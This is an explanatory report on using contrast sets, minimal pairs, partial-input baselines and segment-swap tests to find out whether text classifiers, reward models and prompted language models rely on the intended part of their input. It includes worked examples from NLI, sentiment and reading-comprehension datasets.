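# Contrast sets and minimal pairs for testing which part of an input a text classifier relies on

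## What these tests ask and the terms they use

A text classifier is any system that assigns a label to a text. Examples include a spam filter, a language model prompted to mark reviews as positive or negative, and an activation probe, which is a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal states as input. Any of these can give the right label for the wrong reason. Suppose the task is to label the sentiment towards the burgers in the restaurant review "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries". The correct label is positive. A classifier that responds to "tasty" gets this right, but so does one that responds to "crispy", which would have given the same label even if the reviewer had disliked the burgers.

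The example comes from *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries* (Xing, Jin and colleagues, 2020), a study of restaurant and laptop reviews. Researchers can use contrast sets and minimal pairs to tell the two classifiers apart. They edit only one part of the review and check whether the classifier's label changes when, and only when, it should.

In the burger task, "Tasty burgers" is the intended segment, the part of the input that should determine the label under the task's definition. The rest, "and crispy fries", is outside context, which should not affect the label. If the task were to judge the fries instead, the two parts would swap roles. A classifier "reads" a part of its input if changing that part alone can change the label it predicts; the term does not imply comprehension. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the task is about. For example,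 if reviewers who like the burgers also tend to like the fries, the quality of the fries is a shortcut for judging the burgers.

Papers in this field don't agree on what to call the part of the input a classifier should rely on and the rest of the input. In an example from Xing and colleagues, the "target" is only the word "burgers", and the "context" is the sentence around it, including "tasty". *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses "context" in its reading-comprehension examples for the passage a system has to read to answer. "The classifier relied on the context" may therefore describe a fault or not, depending on who wrote it. From here on, this report uses "intended segment" and "outside context" instead of "target" and "context".

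### Why test accuracy does not settle it

Test accuracy is the share of held-out examples that a classifier labels correctly. Suppose a test set has 1,000 reviews, each describing two dishes and labeled positive or negative for only one of them, and in 800 reviews the reviewer felt the same way about both. A classifier that uses only the description of the other dish, and classifies it perfectly, gets exactly those 800 right and scores 80%. A classifier that uses only the description of the correct dish but misclassifies one in five also scores 80%, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

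The figure of 800 is realistic. Xing and colleagues found that everything the reviewer mentioned got the same sentiment in 83.9% of items in the laptop test set and 79.6% in the restaurant test set, the two sets that most work on this task uses.

More data of the same kind would not help, because the training and test sets normally come from the same collection process and share its gaps. Jia and Liang (2017) argued more generally in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* that average accuracy rewards reliance on any superficial cue that is usually predictive. Scoring only the 200 reviews that give the two dishes different verdicts is sensible if there are enough of them. But these reviews may also differ from the others in length and wording, so a drop in accuracy on them has several possible causes. Comparing each review with an edited version avoids this problem,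 because the two differ only in the edit.

### Two kinds of edit and four classifiers

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one small, deliberate way. Gardner and colleagues introduced the term "contrast set" for an original test example (the pivot) together with small edits of it, most of which change the correct label. Their formal definition is looser than this practice and allows any sample of inputs within some distance of the pivot, each with its correct label. They let experts judge the distance, since nobody has a good general measure of how far apart two sentences are.

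An edit is label-changing if it changes the correct label, and label-preserving if it does not. For the burger question, "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" is a label-changing edit of the original review, and "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries" is a label-preserving one. The table gives the answers of four idealised classifiers. The last labels the original correctly and gives every edited version the opposite label.

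| Review | Correct label for the burgers | Reads only the burgers | Reads only the fries | Always answers positive | Flips at any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" (original) | positive | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" (label-changing) | negative | negative | positive (wrong) | positive (wrong) | negative |
| "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries" (label-preserving) | positive | positive | negative (wrong) | positive | negative (wrong) |

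All four classifiers label the original correctly, which illustrates why test accuracy can't show what a classifier relies on. If the researcher adds only the label-changing edit, the classifier that relies on what the review says about the burgers passes, but so does the one that changes its answer after any edit. The classifier that always answers positive passes if the only addition is the label-preserving edit. Only the classifier that relies on the burgers passes with both edits.

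An ordinary fault can produce either of the last two columns. Suppose a classifier ignores which dish the question is about and judges the sentence as a whole. Both edited reviews are mixed, so its answers match the "always positive" column if it labels mixed reviews positive and the "flips" column if it labels them negative. Whether a researcher who used only one kind of edit caught this fault would depend on luck. Both edits also change "and" to "but", which Xing and colleagues do to keep the sentence fluent, so a classifier that answers negative whenever "but" occurs would also match the "flips" column.

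A classifier that judges whichever dish comes first would pass even the full set of three sentences. It would fail if asked about the fries.

The correct label of an input *x* is *y*(*x*), the classifier's label is *f*(*x*), and the edited version of the input is *x*′. We assume that the classifier labels the original input correctly, so *f*(*x*) = *y*(*x*).

- After a label-changing edit, *y*(*x*′) ≠ *y*(*x*), and the classifier is at fault if *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*).
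- After a label-preserving edit, *y*(*x*′) = *y*(*x*), and the classifier is at fault if *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*).

When a task has three or more labels, a classifier can change its answer after an edit and still be wrong. Gardner and colleagues therefore score contrast consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the classifier labels every member correctly.

Jia and Liang call a system overstable if it misses a change that matters and oversensitive if it responds to a change that does not. Reducing one fault can make the other worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a classifier of handwritten digits. For 87% of the test images, the classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep giving the correct digit when each pixel's value changed by up to 0.4. The researchers then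 altered images within that limit so that human viewers saw a different digit. The classifier agreed with the humans on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee held, but it covered changes that should have changed the answer. A text classifier trained to ignore all small edits runs the same risk, because a small edit, such as replacing "tasty" with "terrible", can change the correct label.

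### Tasks that need two parts together

The faults described so far involve a classifier relying on too much of the input or on the wrong part of it. In some tasks the correct label depends on two parts together, and the usual fault is that the classifier relies on only one of them.

The main case is natural language inference, where the task is to read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide whether the premise supports the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 such pairs, known as SNLI. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the workers'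 instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the possible one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one.

Here the intended segment is both sentences, and there is almost no outside context. A label-changing edit to one sentence shows whether a classifier uses it. If the hypothesis stays "There are animals outdoors" and "field" becomes "kitchen" in the premise, the correct label changes from entailment to contradiction. A classifier that uses only the hypothesis gives both versions the same label, so it must get one wrong.

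The label changes to contradiction only under the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair in which one sentence says a boat sank in the Pacific and the other says a boat sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences refer to the same boat, and neutral if they may refer to different boats. Anyone who edits an example therefore has to know the task's conventions well enough to choose the correct new label.

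In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It labelled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses often used negation when they needed a false caption, so words like "nobody" and "never" revealed the label.

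That was in 2018, with small models, but the cues still matter for current ones. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) deleted every noun from inference examples and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each system kept. On MultiNLI, a crowdsourced dataset with cues like SNLI's, fine-tuned classifiers and large language models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of it. On ANLI, whose annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models, they kept 14% to 29%.

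MultiNLI may have been in the language models' training data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also looked for signs of memorisation, and found no link between exposure and robustness. They then used two other language models to write new examples, kept the 316 whose labels human readers confirmed, and compared the 168 in MultiNLI's style with the 148 that avoided the best-known cues. All eight language models in the study kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items. One model, Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, did about equally well without nouns on the two older datasets (43% and 38%), though it was tested on only 400 items from each task. This result is the only hint that explicit reasoning weakens the pattern.

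Classifying a speaker's stance has the same two-part structure. One of Gardner and colleagues' examples pairs the question of whether pupils should wear school uniforms with the remark that uniforms emphasise social divisions, and the correct label is "against". Their edit changes the question to whether schools should ban uniforms and leaves the remark alone, so the correct label becomes "for". A classifier that reads only the remark gives both versions the same label and gets at least one wrong.

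### Where minimal pairs come from

The term "minimal pair" comes from phonology, where it means two words that differ in one sound and in meaning, such as "pat" and "bat". Such a pair shows that the difference between those sounds matters in the language. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern applied the same device to testing machines. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The two adjectives appear in much the same contexts, so word statistics should help little in working out what "it" refers to.

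They also warned of items that only appear to test the whole sentence. In a sentence where women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, or because "they" were carcinogenic, a system can work out what "they" refers to by matching the adjective to a noun and ignoring the rest. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that several systems had passed 90% accuracy on the challenge by 2019.

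In language model evaluation, "minimal pair" often has a narrower sense, which Katz (2026) summarises in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*. The researcher takes a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical near-copy and checks which one the model assigns a higher probability. BLiMP, the largest collection Katz describes, holds 67,000 such pairs. This test uses no labels, whereas each input in a minimal pair for a text classifier has its own correct label.

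### Contrast sets and adversarial examples

Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets, though people often class contrast sets as adversarial testing. In the strict sense, an adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the classifier's answer changes while the correct label stays the same. A member of a contrast set typically has a different correct label from its pivot, and it exposes a classifier that fails to change its answer.

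An input is adversarial only in relation to a classifier it fools, whereas an example can belong to a contrast set even if every classifier labels it correctly. Attackers commonly find adversarial inputs by querying the classifier, but Gardner and colleagues want contrast sets written without a model in the loop, so that the edits depend on the task rather than the quirks of one system.

People use "adversarial example" much more loosely than this. The broadest accepted definition, as cited by Tramèr and colleagues, is any input that an attacker designs to make a model err, whether or not the correct label changes. They call an input an "invariance-based adversarial example" if its correct label changes but the model's answer does not, which is what happens when a model fails a label-changing edit.

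Jia and Liang's "adversarial" test appends a sentence to a passage that is worded like the question but is about something else. The average score of sixteen published question-answering systems fell from 75% to 36%. These are adversarial examples in the strict sense because the correct answer does not change, yet Jia and Liang diagnose overstability because the systems could not tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares its words. Xing and colleagues use "adversarial training" to mean training on a mixture of label-changing and label-preserving edits. Readers therefore cannot tell from the phrase "adversarial test set" which kind of edit a set contains, and have to check whether the correct labels changed.

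## Removing or swapping a whole part of the input

The coarsest tests remove a whole part of the input or replace it with something else. A program can do this to thousands of examples without hand-written edits. A researcher who trains a new classifier on one part of each example learns about the dataset, but to learn about an existing classifier, the researcher has to alter that classifier's input by deleting a part or replacing it with the corresponding part of another example.

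### Training a classifier on one part

A partial-input baseline is a separate classifier trained and tested on only one part of the input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes four steps: choosing the part, cutting every training and test example down to it, training a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and testing it on the reduced test set. If the model's accuracy is well above the share of examples with the most common label, that part alone carries information about the label.

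In natural language inference, researchers usually keep the hypothesis and remove the premise. Gururangan and colleagues obtained the 67% on SNLI with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier whose only features are which words and two-word phrases occur. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on genres in the training data and 52.3% on other genres, against about 35% for always guessing the most common label.

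There were other cues besides negation. Workers writing neutral hypotheses often added a purpose or a cause, which made the sentences longer. Half of all SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral. Workers writing entailed hypotheses tended to replace specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since their sample hypotheses include "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

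Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test with a neural classifier on ten datasets. The classifier was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six datasets and did no better on the other four. The largest gains came where workers had written hypotheses to fit a given label. The classifier's accuracy was 69.0% on SNLI, against 34.3% for guessing the most common label, and about 55% against 35% on MultiNLI.

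The hypothesis-only classifier even beat the best published full-input result on one dataset, with 86.6% against 80.6%. A program had built that dataset from annotations about event participants, with hypotheses such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing". Judges usually know what they are dismissing, so a reader could guess the label without the premise. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such world knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language. They object more to classifiers that exploit accidental statistical patterns from how people collected the data.

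Having language models write the examples does not remove the cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis reached high accuracy on three datasets written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI's, which suggests that the models produce similar text.

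### What the baseline leaves open

In a further experiment, Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the leading classifiers work the way the baseline does. They divided each test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. They then ran three strong full-input classifiers on both. The best scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones, and Gururangan and colleagues inferred that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts".

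The gap could have other causes, though. Examples that a simple classifier gets wrong probably include more than their share of unusual wording and mistaken labels, which would make them harder for any classifier. The hard score also counts against the strongest version of the claim. A classifier that gave the same answers as the hypothesis-only one would score exactly 0% on the hard examples, because Gururangan and colleagues chose the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. It is hard to see how a classifier could get 72.7% of them right without using the premise.

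The hypothesis-only baseline is a different system from the full-input classifier. On SNLI, its accuracy is 67% whether the full-input classifier looks for negation in the hypothesis or compares the two sentences, because the researcher measures it without running the full-input classifier. A strong baseline therefore shows that the data permit a shortcut, but not whether a given full-input classifier uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue the same in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, using premises they edited by hand.

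A dataset can contain a shortcut even if a classifier that sees only part of the input does poorly on it. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding code words to SNLI. They put A, C or E in each premise and B, D or F in each hypothesis. A with B means entailment, A with F means contradiction and A with D means neutral. The other combinations are assigned so that each code word appears with all three labels. The code word in one sentence therefore doesn't help a classifier predict the label, but a classifier that gets both sentences can score 100% from the code words alone.

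Feng and colleagues then looked for natural patterns of this sort. A hypothesis-only classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model, reached 70.1% accuracy on SNLI. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only version had missed. In one example, the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". The classifier predicted "entailment" from the hypothesis alone, but correctly predicted "contradiction" when "camera" was added. The most similar training examples were captions of children smiling at cameras, paired with hypotheses in which a child cries.

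They count this as an artifact because the extra noun seems useless to a human reader. This is debatable for "camera", since people tend to smile at cameras. But a full-input classifier could use the pattern without relying on the rest of the premise, and a standard hypothesis-only baseline would not detect it.

Developers still use hypothesis-only classifiers to correct how models are trained. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a method that gives less weight to training examples with strong cues in the hypothesis. Leaving this step out lowered SNLI accuracy by 0.2 points. Such a small difference is weak evidence for or against reliance on these cues, because the ordinary test set contains them too.

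### Answer choices without the question

With prompted language models, researchers can skip the separate training and ask the model to answer from one part of the input alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested twelve models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The models answered each item once in full and once from the answer choices only. All twelve beat random guessing without the question. With only the choices, GPT-5 got 55.7% of the items right on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four choices.

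These models can write out their reasoning, so Balepur and colleagues sorted 180 traces from three of them by the strategy used to answer without the question. Some strategies were plainly superficial, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number on the list. In other traces, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the missing question must have been. When a model guessed at the question, its guess matched the real ARC question in 83% of the cases where it then answered correctly and 9% of those where it answered incorrectly.

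Balepur and colleagues' results weaken the assumption that success on a partial input always comes from a shortcut. A model may instead reconstruct the question from the answer choices, which takes knowledge that the test is meant to measure. However, a model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how it reaches an answer, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen some items in training.

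When the cue was superficial, a small edit removed it. In one item, the choices for what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine without seeing the question, because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. After Balepur and colleagues replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", which is also correct, the model chose the glass bottle.

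*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice items, includes a similar check. It prompts a model to answer from the choices and then guess the missing question. A second prompt has a model judge whether the guess matches the original question, or at least whether someone who could answer the guessed question could probably answer the original.

A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it is present. On ARC and on MMLU, a college-level benchmark, accuracy was far higher with the question, so the models must have used it for many items. On the graduate-level Super GPQA, a few models, including GPT-5 Mini, scored about the same with and without the question when they answered directly, but clearly higher with it when they reasoned first.

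### Deleting a part at test time

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, rejected the obvious test of an existing classifier, which is to delete one part of its input and see whether the label changes. Either result is ambiguous. If an inference classifier labels a pair "contradiction" both with and without the premise, it may ignore the premise, or it may use the premise when there is one and otherwise rely on the hypothesis alone. If the label changes, the classifier may have lost information it needed, or it may be behaving erratically on a kind of input that never occurred in its training.

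Deleting even a trivial part of the input can have a large effect. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studied reward models, which score a language model's response to a prompt and which developers use to choose between responses. It measured how far a response's score falls when the response is paired with a random other prompt, then repeated the measurement with the end-of-text marker removed. The marker has no bearing on whether the response fits the prompt, but removing it shrank the fall by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for four of the five reward models that use one. The original fall was typically between 3 and 4 standard deviations.

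Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tried both deletion and swapping on the same reward models, which estimate the probability that a solution to a maths problem is correct. In one experiment, a small language model wrote eight solutions to each problem and the reward model picked one. Xu and colleagues recorded how often the pick was right, averaged over four benchmarks.

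| What the reward model received | Picks that were correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the small model's accuracy without selection) | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 32.2% |
| Solution with another problem's question | 24.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent, and that the importance of understanding the question "is overstated". The deletion result fits this conclusion, since the reward model kept about 70% of its benefit without the question. But the swap result suggests that the question does matter, since a reward model that ignored it would have picked the same solutions after the swap and still scored 35.2%.

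The fall to 24.0% is roughly what a perfect checker would produce. When the question comes from another problem, all eight solutions are wrong answers to it, so the checker's picks are no better than chance. The reward model evidently uses the question when there is one. It also performs fairly well when the question is deleted, perhaps because a worked solution usually repeats the important quantities. A researcher who had only tried deletion could easily have missed that the model uses the question.

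### The Counterfactual Attentiveness Test

Elazar and colleagues therefore built their test on segment swaps. A premise taken from another example is an ordinary sentence of the kind the classifier met in training, which an empty space is not. For natural language inference, the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the original examples and keep those it labels entailment or contradiction.
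2. Replace the premise of each with the premise of a randomly chosen example from the same data.
3. Run the classifier again and count how often its label changes.
4. Repeat with five random premises per example and average the results.

The test assumes that two randomly paired sentences are unrelated, so the correct label becomes neutral. It therefore leaves out examples that the classifier already labels neutral, since their label should not change. In other tasks, the default label is "not a paraphrase" when the classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same, and "no answer" when it answers a question from a passage. Elazar and colleagues call the resulting flip rate attentiveness.

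They fine-tuned twelve language models, from BERT to FLAN-T5, on each dataset. All are several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The table lists the flip rates alongside the best partial-input baseline for each dataset. RTE and WANLI, like MultiNLI, are inference datasets; QQP and PAWS are paraphrase datasets; and SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension.

| Dataset | Most common label | Best partial-input baseline | Flip rate after the swap |
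|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 52.7% | 63.2% | 97.0–100% |
| WANLI | 48.3% | 55.7% | 97.8–99.8% |
| MultiNLI | 35.4% | 61.7% | 46.9–81.8% |
| QQP | 63.2% | 78.8% | 97.1–99.9% |
| PAWS | 55.8% | 58.6% | 78.7–100% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 33.4% | 98.5% | 97.6–99.5% |

The results on MultiNLI stand out. The large version of BERT, for instance, changed its label in 64.3% of cases. In the other 35.7%, it still answered "entailment" or "contradiction" about a premise on an unrelated subject. The only lower figure, 46.9%, is less informative because it comes from a model that had barely learned the task and got only 60.9% of ordinary examples right.

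In five of the six model families, the larger version was more accurate on MultiNLI than the smaller one but had a lower, and therefore worse, flip rate. DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.3% with size, while its flip rate fell from 78.8% to 68.6%.

A strong partial-input baseline was a poor guide to what the full-input classifiers relied on. On QQP, a baseline given only one question of each pair scored 78.8%, but every classifier trained on both questions had a flip rate of at least 97%. Elazar and colleagues also cite SQuAD 2.0, but that evidence is weaker than it looks because their "question-only" baseline also received a random passage with the correct answer inserted. Finding the phrase that doesn't belong is easier than the real task, which would explain why this baseline beat the same model with the full input (98.5% against 89.6%).

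The high flip rate on SQuAD 2.0 may also be easy to achieve. A system that copies its answer from the passage cannot repeat that answer if the new passage lacks those words. If any change of answer counts as a flip, such a system would score close to 100% even if it picked phrases at random.

PAWS shows the opposite combination, with hardly any signal in one sentence alone but flip rates of 78.7% to 85.9% for three of the classifiers. The dataset was built by scrambling words, so most pairs consist of nearly the same words in a different order. A pair of unrelated sentences is unlike anything in that training set. A swap therefore has some of the same trouble as a deletion, and a low flip rate may partly reflect the strangeness of the pair.

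Elazar and colleagues also tested prompted models. Given only instructions, GPT-3 got 53.7% of MultiNLI examples right and had a flip rate of 92.9%. With nine worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose to 77.4% and its flip rate fell to 62.0%. They suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised MultiNLI, which would make it do well on the original pairs and badly on new combinations. Without examples, the model may also have predicted "neutral" more readily, which would raise its flip rate regardless of how well it used the premise. Worked examples did not lower every model's flip rate, since that of the largest FLAN-T5 model stayed near 99% with or without them.

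Memory can also mislead a model that already takes the hypothesis to be true. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) replaced premises at random too, and separately asked each language model whether the hypothesis was true. The models wrongly answered "entailment" more often when they had judged the hypothesis true. In these cases the model seems to judge whether the hypothesis is true in general instead of whether it follows from the premise. A hypothesis-only baseline trained on the dataset's wording could miss this fault entirely, because the fault depends on knowledge the model had before it saw the dataset.

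### Checking the assumed label

The test depends on the default label being correct for the new pairs. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped examples by hand in each dataset. The correct label had changed as they assumed in all 50 examples from each of the three inference datasets and the two paraphrase datasets, and in 98% of those from SQuAD 2.0. The lowest rate was 92%, for a dataset of questions about images. Many were yes-or-no questions, and "no" sometimes remained correct for the new image.

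SNLI failed the check, with "neutral" correct for only 70% of the swapped pairs. In one pair, the premise describes a man pointing at a drawing on a chalkboard, and the swapped-in hypothesis describes a person in a hat walking over rough ground with a big bag. Under SNLI's same-scene convention, the correct label is "contradiction". The same few characters (a man, a woman, a boy) appear in so many captions that random pairs often seem to be about the same person. The test would have penalized a classifier for correctly keeping the label "contradiction", so Elazar and colleagues left SNLI out.

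The check takes an afternoon and can show that the whole test is invalid, so it is best done before running the classifier. Datasets with a narrow range of subjects are the most likely to fail it.

### What a random swap cannot detect

A classifier can pass this test with little understanding of the sentences. For example, it could answer "neutral" whenever the premise and hypothesis share no important words, and otherwise answer "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains a negation and "entailment" if it doesn't. Random sentences rarely have important words in common, so after a swap this classifier would nearly always change its answer to "neutral" and score close to 100%. It would also answer that "The dogs chased the men" entails "The men chased the dogs". Elazar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend reporting ordinary accuracy alongside the flip rate.

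The same limit applies to their most striking result. They retrained the large T5 model on MultiNLI after adding, for every pair labelled entailment or contradiction, a copy with a random premise and the label "neutral". The flip rate rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and accuracy on ordinary examples stayed at 89.3%. The repair takes little effort and fixes the fault it targets, since the retrained model no longer confidently predicts entailment or contradiction for unrelated sentences.

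But the extra training examples came from the same procedure as the test, and a model can learn to recognise a random pair from the change of subject alone. The unchanged accuracy is equally compatible with a model that now reads every premise closely and one that has learned to spot unrelated pairs but treats all others as before. Putting swapped examples into GPT-3's prompt raised the flip rate from 66.2% to 76.7% in that comparison, but lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 66.4%.

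A harder version of the test uses replacements that resemble the original. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this on reward models, using HelpSteer2, a collection of prompts and human-rated responses. They first scored each response under its own prompt and under four random ones. For most of the models, the response's own prompt gave the highest of the five scores at least 98% of the time. They then had a language model write three related prompts for each original, on a similar subject but asking for something else. Scores dropped less with these. For the reward model ArmoRM, the drop was 1.9 standard deviations, compared with 3.65 for random prompts, and for three other models it was about a third smaller than with random prompts. So a good part of the drop from a random swap reflects sensitivity to the subject.

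They also checked whether the new prompt lowered the score regardless of the response. They replaced every response with the same polite sentence, which only promised to help, and repeated the comparison. The original prompt then scored higher than all the random ones about 20% of the time, as expected by chance with five prompts. The drop after a random swap therefore came from the mismatch between prompt and response. With the related prompts, two of the reward models still gave the original the highest score in 43% and 47% of cases, compared with 25% by chance, so some of the drop for those two models came from the wording of the prompts themselves.

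## Hand-edited contrast sets that change the correct label

Unlike a random swap, a hand edit can keep an example's subject, style and most of its wording while changing just enough to make a different label correct. To label both versions correctly, the classifier has to respond to that change. Editing by hand takes more work, so hand-edited sets usually hold a few hundred items, whereas a program can swap segments in many thousands.

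### Filling gaps around single examples

Gardner and colleagues designed contrast sets to deal with "systematic gaps", which are kinds of examples that are possible but that a dataset's collection process rarely produces. In SNLI, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in entailment examples, although one sentence about a cat can follow from another. A classifier can learn that "cat" rules out entailment, and the test set will not expose the mistake. DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, has other gaps. The most frequent answer to its "How many" questions is 2, and questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the paragraph.

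Language varies in too many ways for a test set to cover them all, so Gardner and colleagues add new examples close to individual test examples. They picture the data as points on a plane. The true border between two labels winds about, but the collected points happen to lie where a straight line separates them. A researcher can find where the straight line is wrong by adding points close to an existing one, on both sides of the true border.

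The formal version treats a decision boundary as the assignment of a correct label to every possible input, since sentences do not form a continuous space with surfaces in it. The local decision boundary around a pivot *x* is the set

{(*x*′, *y*(*x*′)) : *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε},

where *d* is a measure of distance and ε a cut-off. A contrast set *C*(*x*) is any sample from this set, usually chosen so that *y*(*x*′) ≠ *y*(*x*). For *N* pivots *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, contrast consistency is

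(1/*N*) × the number of pivots *x*ᵢ for which *f*(*x*′) = *y*(*x*′) for every *x*′ in *C*(*x*ᵢ) and for *x*ᵢ itself.

The edits have to be small so that they change the correct label but leave the original's shortcuts in place. A review worded like most negative reviews should still resemble them after an edit makes it positive. In one film review, the writer is "extremely tolerant" and feels "quite sick by the end". In the edited version, the writer is "extremely amused" and feels "quite happy by the end", but still mentions having had high hopes and having read a bad review in the paper. In a dataset about the order of events, an astronaut "followed a normal progression once she was picked", and the edit changes "once" to "before". In a set for grammatical parsing, "They demanded talks with local US commanders" becomes "They demanded talks with great urgency", so the "with" phrase now describes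 the demanding instead of the talks.

### Results on ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten existing datasets and ran a system at or near the best published performance on each. The table shows eight of the ten. Most scores are percentages of correct answers, but those for DROP and Quoref give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

| Dataset and task | Edited examples | Score on original test | Score on edited examples | Contrast consistency |
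|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM: is a remark for or against a claim? | 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES: which of two events came first? | 401 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a paragraph | 339 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Quoref: questions that turn on what a pronoun refers to | 700 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
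| English parsing: what does a phrase modify? | 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| MC-TACO: common-sense questions about time | 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| DROP: counting and arithmetic over a paragraph | 947 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

Every system scored lower on the edited examples, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. These drops are a poor way to compare datasets because the systems, scores and kinds of edit all differ.

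Systems may score lower on the edited examples because these are harder or because some of their new labels are wrong. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four datasets by answering at least 100 original examples and one edit of each themselves, with nobody judging their own edits. Their score fell by 0.4 points on IMDb (from 94.3 to 93.9), 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES, a dataset about applying causal statements to new situations, and 6.8 on Quoref. These declines don't explain most of the systems' drop on IMDb and ROPES. On Quoref, the human score fell nearly half as much as the system's, so harder or noisier items may account for a good part of that result. The check did not cover DROP, MC-TACO or the parsing set, which had the three largest drops.

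Results on DROP also suggest that extra difficulty is not the main cause. Many of the DROP edits deliberately add a step of reasoning, which should make a question harder for anyone. Yet in a sample of 100 edits, the system scored highest on these (67.5), lower on edits that reversed the meaning of a phrase, such as changing "shortest" to "longest" (53.2), and lowest on edits that changed the order of events (47.3). The low score on event order also fits the gap in the original data, where a system could do well by assuming that events happened in the order the paragraph gives them.

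Most edits took one to three minutes, or about 17 to 50 hours for a thousand. For PERSPECTRUM, one person spent a minute reversing each claim, and two others spent a minute each checking the label. Three people spent about 70 hours writing and checking 588 edited film reviews, or about seven minutes per review, because a whole review has to stay coherent when its verdict changes. A parsing edit took ten to fifteen minutes because few sentences allowed the change and the annotator had to redo part of the grammatical analysis.

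### What contrast consistency adds to accuracy

When a task has two labels and each original has one label-changing edit, a classifier that ignores the edited part gives both versions the same label and gets exactly one right. Its accuracy over the pairs is 50%, and its consistency, the share of pairs with both answers right, is 0%. A classifier that guesses at random also has an accuracy of 50%, but its consistency is ½ × ½ = 25%. Consistency therefore distinguishes the two classifiers where accuracy cannot, and a value well below 25% suggests that a classifier fails to react to the edit, which is a more specific fault than guessing.

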